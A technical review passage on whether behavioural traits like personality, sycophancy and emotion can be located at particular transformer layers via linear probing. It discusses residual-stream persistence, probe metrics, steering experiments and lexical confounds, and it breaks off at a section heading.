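# Do behavioural traits sit at particular layers of a transformer? Layer-by-layer probing and its confounds

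## What a layer holds and how a probe reads it

Researchers use layer-by-layer probing to study the internal activity of language models. They collect texts that differ in some property, run them through a model, and record the numbers the model computes at each layer. For each layer, they then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from that layer's numbers. A plot of the probes' scores by layer is called a layer profile. Early studies applied the method to images and grammar, and more recent ones have applied it to behavioural traits, meaning tendencies in how a model responds, such as extraversion, refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

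Trait studies often report that a probe works well in the middle or late layers of a model. Some also assign different traits to different depths. The second claim is much stronger, and it matters in practice because anyone who wants to monitor or alter a trait inside a model has to choose a layer. Whether layer-by-layer probe scores support that claim depends on what a layer contains and what the scores measure.

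### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, drawing at each token on the vectors of that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

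Neither block replaces the vector that enters it. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that the whole layer performs the update

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector entering layer l and f stands for everything the two blocks contribute. Inside f, the model normalises the vector before each block, rescaling it to a standard size. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this placement as the consistent practice in modern models. The normalised copy goes only into the block. The running total stays as it is, and its length, the activation norm, usually grows with depth.

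Writing the update out from the beginning shows what a probe at layer l has in front of it:

h(l) = h(0) + f(h(0)) + f(h(1)) + … + f(h(l−1))

with each layer applying its own f. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Once a layer has added something, they argue, it persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". Suppose layer 8 adds a component that marks a request as harmful, and nothing afterwards cancels it. The component is still in the sum at layer 20, and a probe there can score well on the strength of it. A high score at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 computed the trait.

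*From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) found that, in a vision-language model, the residual stream vector was 100 to 1,000 times longer than the vector one feed-forward block adds to it through the first two-thirds of the network, and still slightly more than 10 times longer in the final layers. If language models are similar, adjacent layers hold nearly the same vector, so adjacent points on a layer profile are far from independent measurements.

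Later layers can erase what an earlier layer wrote, though. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked the output of one first-layer attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block) in a four-layer model. The share of that output remaining in the residual stream stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block, where six of the eight heads wrote something close to its negative. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, the share stayed at 0.91. This is one head in one very small model, so it shows that erasure occurs but not how common it is.

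A probe can also fail to detect a property that is still present in the model's activations. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) probed two models of about a billion parameters for categories of linguistic trait. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose through the early and middle layers and then levelled off. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was highest at the input and fell to chance by the last layer, although the distance between the class averages did not peak until layer 25. The paper interprets this to mean that the categories remained in the activations in a form that a linear classifier could no longer separate.

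Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design that gives each block a weighted average of all earlier outputs and computes the weights separately for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant of this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream into several parallel copies and mixes them between layers. When the weights vary by layer, an early output can be nearly absent from one layer's input but present again in a later layer's, so the persistence argument would need reworking for such models. The argument holds for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that appear often in the probing literature.

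### Presence and ease of reading

Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer without any new information about the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), who brought linear probes to computer vision, explained why layers cannot add such information in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Each layer is a function of the one before, and by the data processing inequality, a function of some data cannot hold more information about the input than the data did. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last point they measured, because the later layers held information already in the image in a form that a linear classifier could use.

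Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The same holds for the full set of token vectors at any layer. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that produced the same vector. A sufficiently complex decoder could therefore, in principle, recover any label that depends only on the prompt from any layer. A low score from a linear probe means that the label is hard to read linearly at that layer.

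The inequality applies to the vectors of all tokens together, but most trait profiles use a single token's vector. At the input, the last token's vector reflects only that token and its position, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the preceding words. Part of the early rise in such a profile therefore comes from new information reaching that position from elsewhere in the text, and this will happen for almost any trait.

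### How researchers make a layer profile

Probing begins with contrasting examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) prompted a model to show, and then not to show, each of 53 traits, and collected both sets of responses. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead gave a model descriptions with known scores on the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In such designs the data set defines the trait, so a probe for "agreeableness" detects whatever distinguishes the examples with that label.

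Next the researchers run each example through the model and save the residual stream at every layer. They usually keep one position, often the last token, though some studies average over all the tokens of a response. Each layer now has one vector per example, and the researchers fit a separate probe to each layer. The most common kind is logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies to the stream in essentially this form:

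P(trait present | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The product w·h measures how far the activation extends along the direction w, and σ turns the result into a probability. For numerical labels such as Big Five scores, linear regression replaces logistic regression.

A simpler method skips the training. It averages the activations of the examples with the trait, averages those without it, and subtracts:

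Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference-of-means direction, Δμ, ignores how widely the examples scatter within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, relate it to a classical alternative, the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from dimensions in which examples of the same group differ a lot. The discriminant usually separates the groups better, but the plain difference is the usual choice for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs.

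The probe then has to classify examples that played no part in fitting it. How the researchers divide the data matters here. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness set has several true and false answers to each question, so they split it by question, which keeps answers to one question from appearing on both sides. The score may be accuracy, or it may be AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

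AUROC = P(w·h⁺ > w·h⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, it needs no cut-off and does not change if every activation at a layer is multiplied by the same positive number. Neither measure shows whether the probe found the trait in the activations or memorised its training examples. Researchers address this problem with control tasks, in which they assign the labels at random.

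Plotting the scores by layer gives the profile, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a typical one. Its probe identifies prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model responds in a divergent mode. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It reaches a maximum of 0.866 and stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

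Most papers reduce such a curve to one number. The best layer is the layer with the highest score, and on the curve just described it falls somewhere on a plateau forty layers long. The centre of mass uses every layer. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, define it as

CoM = Σ l·a(l) / Σ a(l)

where a(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l and both sums run over all layers. Dividing by the index of the last layer puts it on a scale of relative depth from 0 to 1, which allows comparison between models of different sizes.

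The centre of mass is steadier than the best layer, but fairly insensitive to differences between layers. A flat curve has its centre at exactly 0.5, however well or badly the probe does. If a two-way probe scores 0.5, which is chance, throughout the lower half of a network and 0.9 throughout the upper half, its centre of mass is about 0.57, or 0.75 if the chance score is subtracted first. Diera and Scherp found centres near 0.5 for all four word relations they studied (synonyms, antonyms, and more general and more specific terms) in each of three models, while the best layers varied in no consistent order. Their curves were fairly flat, with maxima less than 0.1 above the layer average, so centres near the middle were almost inevitable.

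### Three meanings of "localised"

The claim that a trait is localised at layer 14 may mean that the trait becomes readable there, that it is most readable there, or that the model's behaviour depends on what happens there. Sadeghi and Becker's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B show how much the layer can vary across these meanings. They studied truthfulness (true versus false answers to questions) and sentiment (positive versus negative reviews), which are not personality traits, but the method is the same. To steer the model, they added the difference-of-means direction, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length.

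| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The steering effects are in different units for the two concepts, so only their rise and fall across layers can be compared. A probe can already read truthfulness easily at layer 4, where steering has no useful effect. Truthfulness is most readable at layer 14 and most steerable at layer 10. At layer 28 the probe still scores 0.937, but steering has almost no effect. More than one layer can therefore be a correct answer to where truthfulness is "localised", depending on whether the criterion is probing or steering.

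Some apparent disagreements between studies may come from this ambiguity. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that probes could identify which Big Five dimension a text concerned, starting about a fifth of the way through every model tested. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that placed personality signals in middle and upper layers. It suggests that cues for recognising a personality concept appear early, while the signals that shape a model's own responses depend more on later computation, so both findings could be right.

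Being able to read a property from a layer does not show that the model uses it, whatever the layer's depth. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and nothing in that procedure tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives an example from vision-language models, whose residual streams allowed near-perfect prediction of background details in a picture, though no one had asked about them.

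In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a small transformer to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D. At the token that specifies D, a linear probe recovered this quotient almost perfectly (R² of 0.96 at layer 2, where 1 is perfect), which made it look like a step in the model's calculation. The researchers then replaced what the answer positions received from that token with the corresponding values from another example. The answer never changed when the other example differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the model gave the other example's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore took only D from that token, even though the quotient could be read there. The same quantities were also substantially readable in untrained copies of the network. Behavioural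 traits are very different from arithmetic, but the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is unlikely to be smaller for traits, where nobody can write down the right intermediate steps.

### Layer specificity and the shared-curve hypothesis

To say that two traits sit at different depths is to make a claim about a difference between curves. Let s(t, l) be the score for trait t at layer l, and split it into parts:

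s(t, l) = m + a(t) + b(l) + c(t, l)

Here m is the overall average, a(t) is how easy trait t is to read in general, and b(l) is how easy traits in general are to read at layer l. The last term, c(t, l), is a statistical interaction, the extent to which a layer suits one trait more than another. Layer specificity requires this term. A single trait's profile cannot be evidence for it, however sharp the peak, because we cannot tell b from c with only one trait.

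The rival hypothesis is that all traits share one depth curve. A looser version is s(t, l) = a(t) + k(t)·g(l), with k(t) positive. Traits may then differ in how high and how steep their curves are, but they all share the shape g and peak at the same layer. A trait-by-layer interaction alone does not rule out this version, since differences in steepness also produce one. Traits are layer-specific only if their curves rise or peak at different layers.

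The probing columns of the table look very much like a shared curve. Over all ten layers that Sadeghi and Becker measured in that model, sentiment leads truthfulness by 0.018 to 0.029, while each curve moves by at least 0.065, and both peak at layer 14. Their third concept, whether the model can produce a correct answer to a question, peaks at layer 28. But its score there is 0.921, against 0.915 at layer 14, and the 95% intervals overlap, so its best layer alone is not good evidence that it sits far deeper than the other two. In the steering columns, truthfulness fades after layer 10 while sentiment remains strong to the end, so two concepts can share a probing curve and still differ in where intervention works.

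Results from other settings also suggest shared curves. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) measured how closely the similarities among 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5 7B matched those in human data. The match peaked at layer 20 under all three ways of prompting, and the paper notes that earlier work had selected the same layer of that model for unrelated traits. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a broad set of text tasks layer by layer and found a few types of curve. Classification, retrieval and similarity tasks all improved up to the middle layers, dipped, and recovered near the top. Clustering, however, mostly kept improving with depth.

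Some studies have found real differences in depth, however. Ferrando and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model, which represented parts of speech in earlier layers than coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Darade and Thorat's probes read the power of B best at layer 0 and the final answer best at layer 9. In both cases one property plausibly builds on the other, so there is reason to expect an order. No comparable reason is obvious for agreeableness and extraversion, or for sycophancy and refusal.

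## Where published studies place personality traits

Studies of the Big Five in models of roughly seven billion parameters have variously placed personality about a fifth of the way through the network, at its midpoint, or in its upper layers. The researchers used different criteria for locating a trait, and their layer-by-layer curves are more alike than their conclusions. Few compared the depths of different traits.

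### A plateau at the ceiling

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the most models, 11, in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*. They told each model to adopt one of three personalities (neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness) and asked for its opinion on a topic, such as the Venetian island of Murano. They saved the vector of the last prompt token at each layer, before the model had produced any answer, and trained a single linear classifier per layer to predict which of the three personalities the prompt had named. Combining 1,600 topics with the three personalities gave them 4,800 examples, and they used 70% for training. They concluded that models encode personality for responding mainly in their middle and upper layers.

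Their score was V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to measure how much of the information in some data a limited observer can use. An encrypted message holds everything that was in the original text, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it does add usable information. V-information can therefore rise with depth for the same reason that probe accuracy can.

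The V stands for the family of predictors that the observer may use, which here is the family of linear classifiers. The measure compares the best predictor that sees the activations R with the best one that sees nothing:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log f[R](Y)]

Here Y is the label, f[R](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label, and ∅ is an empty input, for which Ju and colleagues used vectors of zeros. The term −log f is the predictor's log loss, E averages it over examples, and "inf" takes the lowest average that any predictor in the family achieves. V-information is therefore the amount by which the activations reduce that lowest average loss. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimated both terms on held-out examples and showed one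 advantage over accuracy. As their models overfitted, V-information fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed, because the models gave correct labels lower probabilities long before they began to choose wrong ones.

The measure has a maximum, however. Surprise cannot be negative, so V-information cannot exceed H_V(Y), and for k equally likely labels H_V(Y) is log k. With three labels the limit is 1.585 in base 2 (bits) or ln 3 = 1.0986 in natural logarithms (nats). The formula that Ju and colleagues print uses base 2, but their scores level off at 1.0986, so they evidently computed them in nats. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

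| Layers | V-information | Share of ln 3 | Typical probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.4174 | 38% | 0.51 |
| 4–7 | 0.8813 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 8–11 | 1.0436 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 12–15 | 1.0982 | 100% | above 0.999 |
| 16–31 | 1.0985 to 1.0999 | 100% | above 0.999 |

The last column is e^I / 3, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the probe gave to the correct label, assuming equally common labels. From layer 12 onwards the probe is almost certain and almost always right, so its score has almost no room to rise. (The 1.0999 slightly exceeds the limit, which can happen because both terms are estimates from a finite test set.) The curve would look the same if the signal for the instructed personality doubled or halved in strength between layers 12 and 31, so "middle and upper layers" describes where this test stops distinguishing between layers.

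The other ten models are similar. Each reaches at least 96% of ln 3 in some band of four layers, and already reaches between 63% and 89% of it in layers 4–7. In a 32-layer model those layers lie at relative depths of 0.13 to 0.23, so most of the rise happens low in the network. Only the curve for Qwen 2.5 7B Base is irregular, dropping from 0.976 in layers 4–7 to 0.916 in layers 12–15 before recovering to 1.075 near the top. The ceiling also limits how much instruction tuning can improve the middle and upper layers. The improvement found there was 1% to 3%, but most of the base models had only a few per cent left to gain.

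These scores come from a three-way classifier, which gives one number per layer for all three personalities together, so there are no separate profiles for neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness. The study's closest thing to a comparison between traits is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, in which neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart in the middle layers with extraversion between them. The plot shows how much the traits differ from each other at a given layer, not the layer at which each becomes readable. The prompt also contained the name of the trait, so the probe may have needed only to detect that word.

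### The early plateau in questionnaire items

*Psychological Concept Neurons* used much less text, only the 60 short statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire with 12 statements for each dimension. The study prompted the model to name the dimension each statement belonged to, and trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the same thing. Because there were so few statements, each probe was trained on 59 and tested on the remaining one, with each statement held out in turn.

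In all the models the researchers tested, accuracy climbed steeply through the early layers, reached a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2, and stayed high to the end. Models with two or three billion parameters had similar curves to larger ones from the same families. The researchers contrasted this early rise with Ju and colleagues' result. In a 32-layer model, though, a relative depth of 0.2 is layer 6, and Ju and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already risen 80% of the way to its ceiling by layers 4–7. The researchers reported the depth at which their curve flattened, while Ju and colleagues reported the layers where theirs was already flat.

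Accuracy in Llama 3 8B was highest at layer 16, exactly halfway up, so reporting only the best layer would have made these statements another case of personality in the middle of the network. In two-dimensional plots, the five personality dimensions formed the clearest clusters in the shallow and middle layers and mixed increasingly after that, although the probe could still separate them. In Ju and colleagues' plots, by contrast, the clusters grew more distinct towards the top. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are a poor guide to what a linear classifier can separate.

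Unlike Ju and colleagues, these researchers drew a separate accuracy curve for each trait, and they noted that the curves differ. Each curve is based on 12 statements, so a single statement changes the accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and at a true accuracy of 0.8 the standard error is about 12 points. With that much noise, only a very large difference in depth between two traits would be detectable. Fitting a probe to 60 examples in thousands of dimensions also risks overfitting.

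### Studies that point to later layers

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 406 fictional characters, including Hermione Granger and Tony Soprano. The model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of each character and explained every answer. The answers gave each character a score on the five traits, and the explanations served as the character's description. The researchers then put each description in the prompt, asked questions on subjects ranging from difficult decisions to the primary colours, and recorded the activations at every layer. The trait labels therefore come only from Llama's answers, with no human ratings.

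For each trait and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters who shared a score, then fitted a linear regression from these averages to the scores. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different scores, so the regression had few points to fit and a good fit at some layer would have meant little. A more informative test applied the regression directions to new material, adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of a trait. The directions separated the two kinds of adjective cleanly, and did so best in the middle to late layers.

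This result is better evidence about the quality of the directions than about where traits sit. It requires a direction learned from character descriptions to work on adjectives as well, which is stricter than requiring a trait to be readable within one data set. A trait could be easy to read in early layers in a form tied to the descriptions, and take a more general form in later layers. The researchers tested all five traits separately but gave one range of depth for all of them, so they too leave open whether, for example, openness peaks before extraversion.

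*DPN-LE* (2026), a study of personality-related neurons, used visual inspection to judge where high and low samples of each Big Five trait separate. It plotted the samples' feed-forward activations along their main directions of variation, using principal component analysis. The samples separated from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and from layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B, at relative depths of about 0.39 and 0.52, and became more distinct in later layers. In each model, the reported onset is the same for all five traits, which fits the hypothesis of a shared curve better than layer specificity.

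A plot of this kind can miss a trait that is already present, because it shows only the directions in which the samples vary most, while a probe can use any direction. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that, at the last token, the directions of greatest variance were almost perpendicular to those that predicted trait scores. Layer 12 may therefore be where a trait becomes one of the largest differences between samples, several layers after a linear probe could first have read it. The same caution applies to Cintas and colleagues' finding that personas separate most clearly towards the deepest layers.

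### Recognising a trait and expressing it

*Psychological Concept Neurons* proposes to reconcile the studies by suggesting that early layers recognise a trait and later ones express it. This explanation depends on how the studies are sorted. The researchers count their own probes as recognition, because the model has to work out which trait a statement describes, and count studies of personas and response personality as expression.

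The direct comparison does not strongly support the idea that models express personality traits at later layers than they recognise them. The idea is plausible, and studies that put a model in character do tend to report later layers. But Ju and colleagues' task, which is meant to test expression, produces a curve that rises mostly at about the same depth as the curve for recognising questionnaire items. Their probe also reads the prompt before the model writes anything, so to predict the label it has to detect which personality the prompt asked for, which is arguably recognition too.

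The researchers' interventions on neurons seem at first to support the distinction. They scored each feed-forward unit in Llama 3 8B by how selectively it responded to the statements of one dimension, then forced the most selective 30% to extreme values, high for a target dimension and low for the original one. At layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, the combined intervention moved the probe's answer to the target in more than 80% of cases for some dimensions. Raising the target's units was enough to produce clean shifts, while lowering the original dimension's units mostly scattered the answers over the remaining dimensions.

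The label that the model generated was much harder to change. When the researchers intervened on the most selective 30% of units across the entire network, they shifted the label to the target in about half of cases at best. Extraversion was the easiest to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or neuroticism often produced "extraversion" instead, and attempts to induce conscientiousness or openness had weak effects. When the researchers intervened only at layer 16, the success rate was close to zero.

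So the layer with the best probe gave almost no control over the model's answer, which is the important result for anyone choosing a layer to intervene on. However, it is weak evidence about expression. The model's output in this experiment was a single token naming the dimension, so the model was also doing a recognition task when it answered. The experiment therefore shows a gap between a probe's reading and the model's own output on the same task. Part of this gap probably arises because the units at layer 16 write directly into the residual stream that the probe reads, whereas the model's answer also depends on what the later layers do.

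Better evidence comes from a study of emotion that varied only the prompt. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) used the usual method, training a logistic regression on the last token at each layer, to tell which of six emotions a text expressed. An emotion in a text is not a personality trait of the model, but the task is clearly one of recognition. They ran the same texts with no instruction, with a one-sentence question about the emotion, with a longer version of that question, and with two worked examples. The table gives the probe's accuracy on Twitter posts in Llama 3.1 8B, where always answering "joy" would score 0.35.

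| Instruction | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 3–4, 6–7 |
| Short question | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 25–27 |
| Longer wording | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 5–9 |
| Worked examples | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 24–26 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt moves the best layer for probing emotion from the first quarter of the network to the last. The model, posts, labels and type of probe are the same in every row, and no row requires the model to express an emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar say this sensitivity to the prompt explains why Di Palma and colleagues, using bare texts, placed emotion in early layers, while Tak and colleagues, using worked examples, placed it in intermediate ones.

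The researchers explain the pattern by what the model has to predict next. If the next token should name an emotion, later layers preserve and strengthen that information. If not, they may replace it with whatever helps to continue the text. This is similar to the recognition-and-expression idea, which also ties later layers to output. The longer prompt fits this explanation less well, because it is also a request for the emotion, like the short question, but its curve looks like the one with no instruction. The researchers included it to check whether the advantage of worked examples came from prompt length, and found that length alone did not help. The result also shows that two requests with the same meaning can produce opposite profiles.

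The results also depend on how plainly the texts express the emotion. On scenarios that a language model wrote to evoke a particular emotion, the probe reached 0.94 by layer 7 without any instruction and stayed near or above that level. The curve lacks the early drop seen on the Twitter data, and so many layers are nearly tied that identifying the best one is not very informative.

Differences in prompts, data and criteria are therefore enough to explain why some studies place personality in early layers and others in late ones. The recognition-and-expression hypothesis may still be right about what later layers do. To test it, researchers would need to train two sets of probes for the same trait in the same model, one on descriptions of the trait and the other on an equal number of the model's own responses showing it. The existing comparison is between 60 questionnaire statements and 4,800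 role instructions, scored in different units.

### Whether one trait sits deeper than another

*Psychological Concept Neurons* makes the most explicit claim of layer specificity in this literature. The researchers scored each feed-forward unit in Llama 3 8B by how well its activations ranked statements about one trait above all other statements, and kept the top 1,000 units for each trait. These units were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19. Agreeableness units were common in the earliest layers, while neuroticism and openness units were scarce there and became more frequent in the middle and later layers. The researchers concluded that the traits do not all follow the same pattern across layers. They suggested that agreeableness may appear early because instruction tuning rewards cooperative responses.

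This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward units, and each ranking depended on 12 statements against 48. With so many units, some will rank the statements well by chance, and any division of the statements, even a random one, will produce a top 1,000. The layers where the top units fall therefore need to be compared with the layers where they fall when the labels are shuffled. Second, the method counts exceptional units, and their number in a layer may not match how well a dimension can be read from the whole layer. The researchers also found little overlap between the units for different dimensions, but the selection method favours that result, because a unit that ranks extraversion statements highest cannot also rank agreeableness statements highest.

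A second study appears to give each trait its own address. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features, each with its own direction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning, they selected one feature per trait:

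| Trait | Layer of the selected feature |
|---|---|
| Openness | 6 |
| Conscientiousness | 7 |
| Agreeableness | 9 |
| Neuroticism | 12 |
| Extraversion | 13 |

There is good evidence that these features represent traits. Each one responded far more often to reactions high in a trait than to reactions low in it, with the situation held constant. For extraversion, the counts were 429 and 110 out of 500, and 446 and 148 after the researchers reworded all the reactions. Adding the features to the model's activations also changed its behaviour. But the table lists only selected features, so it does not show how strongly each trait is represented at every layer. The researchers searched all layers for candidates that passed a threshold, then selected among them by how the model's responses changed. The openness feature at layer 6 shows that openness has a usable feature there, but there could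 be equally good openness features at layer 13, or extraversion features at layer 6.

The two orders also conflict. Openness has the earliest selected feature in Zhang and colleagues' list, but in the neuron analysis, openness neurons were scarce in shallow layers and more common from the middle onwards. Agreeableness, the early trait in the neuron analysis, is third of five in the list. The studies used different models, although both were 32-layer Llama models of the same size, and one method selects features while the other selects neurons. Still, if traits had a stable order by depth, the two results should agree more closely than they do.

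Maheswaran and Desarkar computed a direction for each emotion and tested how often it ranked a text with that emotion above a text without it. They list the best layer for each emotion on several data sets. Averaging their best layers for Llama 3.1 8B over five data sets gives 21.6 for surprise, 24.2 for fear, 25.2 for sadness, and 26.2 for both anger and happiness, a spread of 4.6 layers. (Disgust is left out because one of the sets lacks it.) Averaging over the same five emotions instead gives a best layer for each data set, ranging from 18.6 on scenarios written by a language model to 28.4 on Twitter posts, a spread of 9.8. In this model, the best layer varied about twice as much across data sets as across emotions.

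In Gemma 2 9B the two spreads are about equal, at 6.4 layers for data sets and 6.0 for emotions, but the order of the emotions changes, with happiness moving from tied for latest in Llama to earliest in Gemma. The individual best layers are also less exact than they look. The researchers built their test pairs by reshuffling training examples, and several emotions reached an accuracy of 1.00 on the machine-written scenarios, so other layers may have tied with the one reported as best.

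In the same study, emotion directions from different data sets differed in early layers, and some in Gemma were even opposed, but they became similar from the intermediate layers onwards. This finding does not depend on picking a peak layer. In the later layers, directions from the machine-written scenarios classified the other data sets about as well as those sets' own directions did. This agrees with the adjective test on Llama 3.3 70B. Later layers seem to represent the property in a form that carries over between kinds of text, and they may do so for many properties at once.

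Three studies of Qwen2.5 7B also point to a single layer, layer 20, for very different traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, the match with human data peaked at layer 20, but that result pools 385 traits, so it doesn't show whether individual traits peak at different layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona directions changed abruptly at layer 20 and then stayed similar to the end of the network. The model's activations on general text shifted most sharply at other layers, so the change at layer 20 is not just a general reorganisation. In *PERSONA* (2026), which tested only layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, steering at layer 20 worked best for 8 of the 10 high and low ends of the Big Five. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Steering at the Source* found the abrupt change at layer 14. The relative depths are 0.74 in Qwen and 0.45 in Llama, and none of the three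 studies establishes a gap that large between two traits.

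## Trait words and instructions that a probe can read directly

In many trait data sets, the wording of the examples reveals the label. If the prompts name the trait, as Ju and colleagues' did, a probe can score well by detecting a single word, whether or not the model represents a personality at that layer. Less obviously, messages from friendly users may share words of thanks and greeting, or the two classes may come from different collections, one written as commands and the other as questions.

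Trait words and instructions that a probe can read directly raise its score, and they can also affect how the score varies across layers. Words become easier or harder to detect as the model processes them, so even a probe that detects only a word will score differently at different layers.

### Two instructions followed through the network

A probe might have to distinguish prompts that begin "Answer as an extravert" from prompts that begin "Answer as a neurotic person". The same questions follow in both sets, and every prompt ends with a question mark.

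At the embedding layer, the result depends on which vectors the probe receives. If the researchers average over all T tokens of a prompt, the probe receives

h̄(0) = (1/T) Σ e(xᵢ)

where e(xᵢ) is the embedding of token i. The word "extravert" adds the same vector to every prompt in one set and to none in the other, so a linear probe can score close to 100% before the model has computed anything. If the researchers keep only the last token, the probe receives the embedding of a question mark every time and can only guess. (Llama models bring in a token's position only inside the attention blocks.)

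From the first attention block onwards, the last token can draw on the trait word. In simplified form, its vector becomes

h(last) = q + α·V·e(trait word)

where q is everything that comes from the rest of the prompt, α is the weight that an attention head gives to the trait word, and V is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it moves. Because both sets contain the same questions, q varies in much the same way in each. The systematic difference between the sets is α·V·[e(extravert) − e(neurotic)]. Even a small α is enough if this difference stands out from the variation between questions in some direction. If a head in layer 2 attends slightly to the trait word, accuracy jumps there and usually stays high, because the copied word persists in the residual stream. The profile then shows an early plateau.

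Suppose instead that the heads that move the trait word to the last position are in layers 10 to 14. Accuracy would then be low in the early layers and rise in the middle. This curve shows only when the word reached the position being read, not that personality emerges at mid-depth. A probe trained to distinguish "Answer as a plumber" from "Answer as a pianist" could give much the same curve.

By the middle layers, the model may also have computed something about how extraverts behave. Near the output, it prepares the first word of its reply, which may be cheerful in one set and worried in the other. This information is more relevant to a trait study than the copied word, but a probe that already scores near 100% from that word cannot score much higher once the information is available.

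Such a cue could make two traits appear to sit at different depths. If the tokenizer keeps "neurotic" whole but splits "extravert" into pieces, the model may take a few layers to combine the pieces, and the accuracy of a probe for extraversion could rise at a later layer for that reason alone.

### How long words remain readable

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* measured how well a linear probe could identify a token from its own vector at each layer. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output. The accuracy of a trait probe that depended on word identity could therefore dip and rise again for reasons unrelated to the trait.

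Wording still influences the activations in layers where individual tokens are hard to identify. In a second test, the researchers compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but meant something else. They counted a success when the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred at every depth and were most common in roughly the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to identify. Probing a layer after these therefore reduces the influence of shared wording but does not remove it.

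### Predicting the label from the text alone

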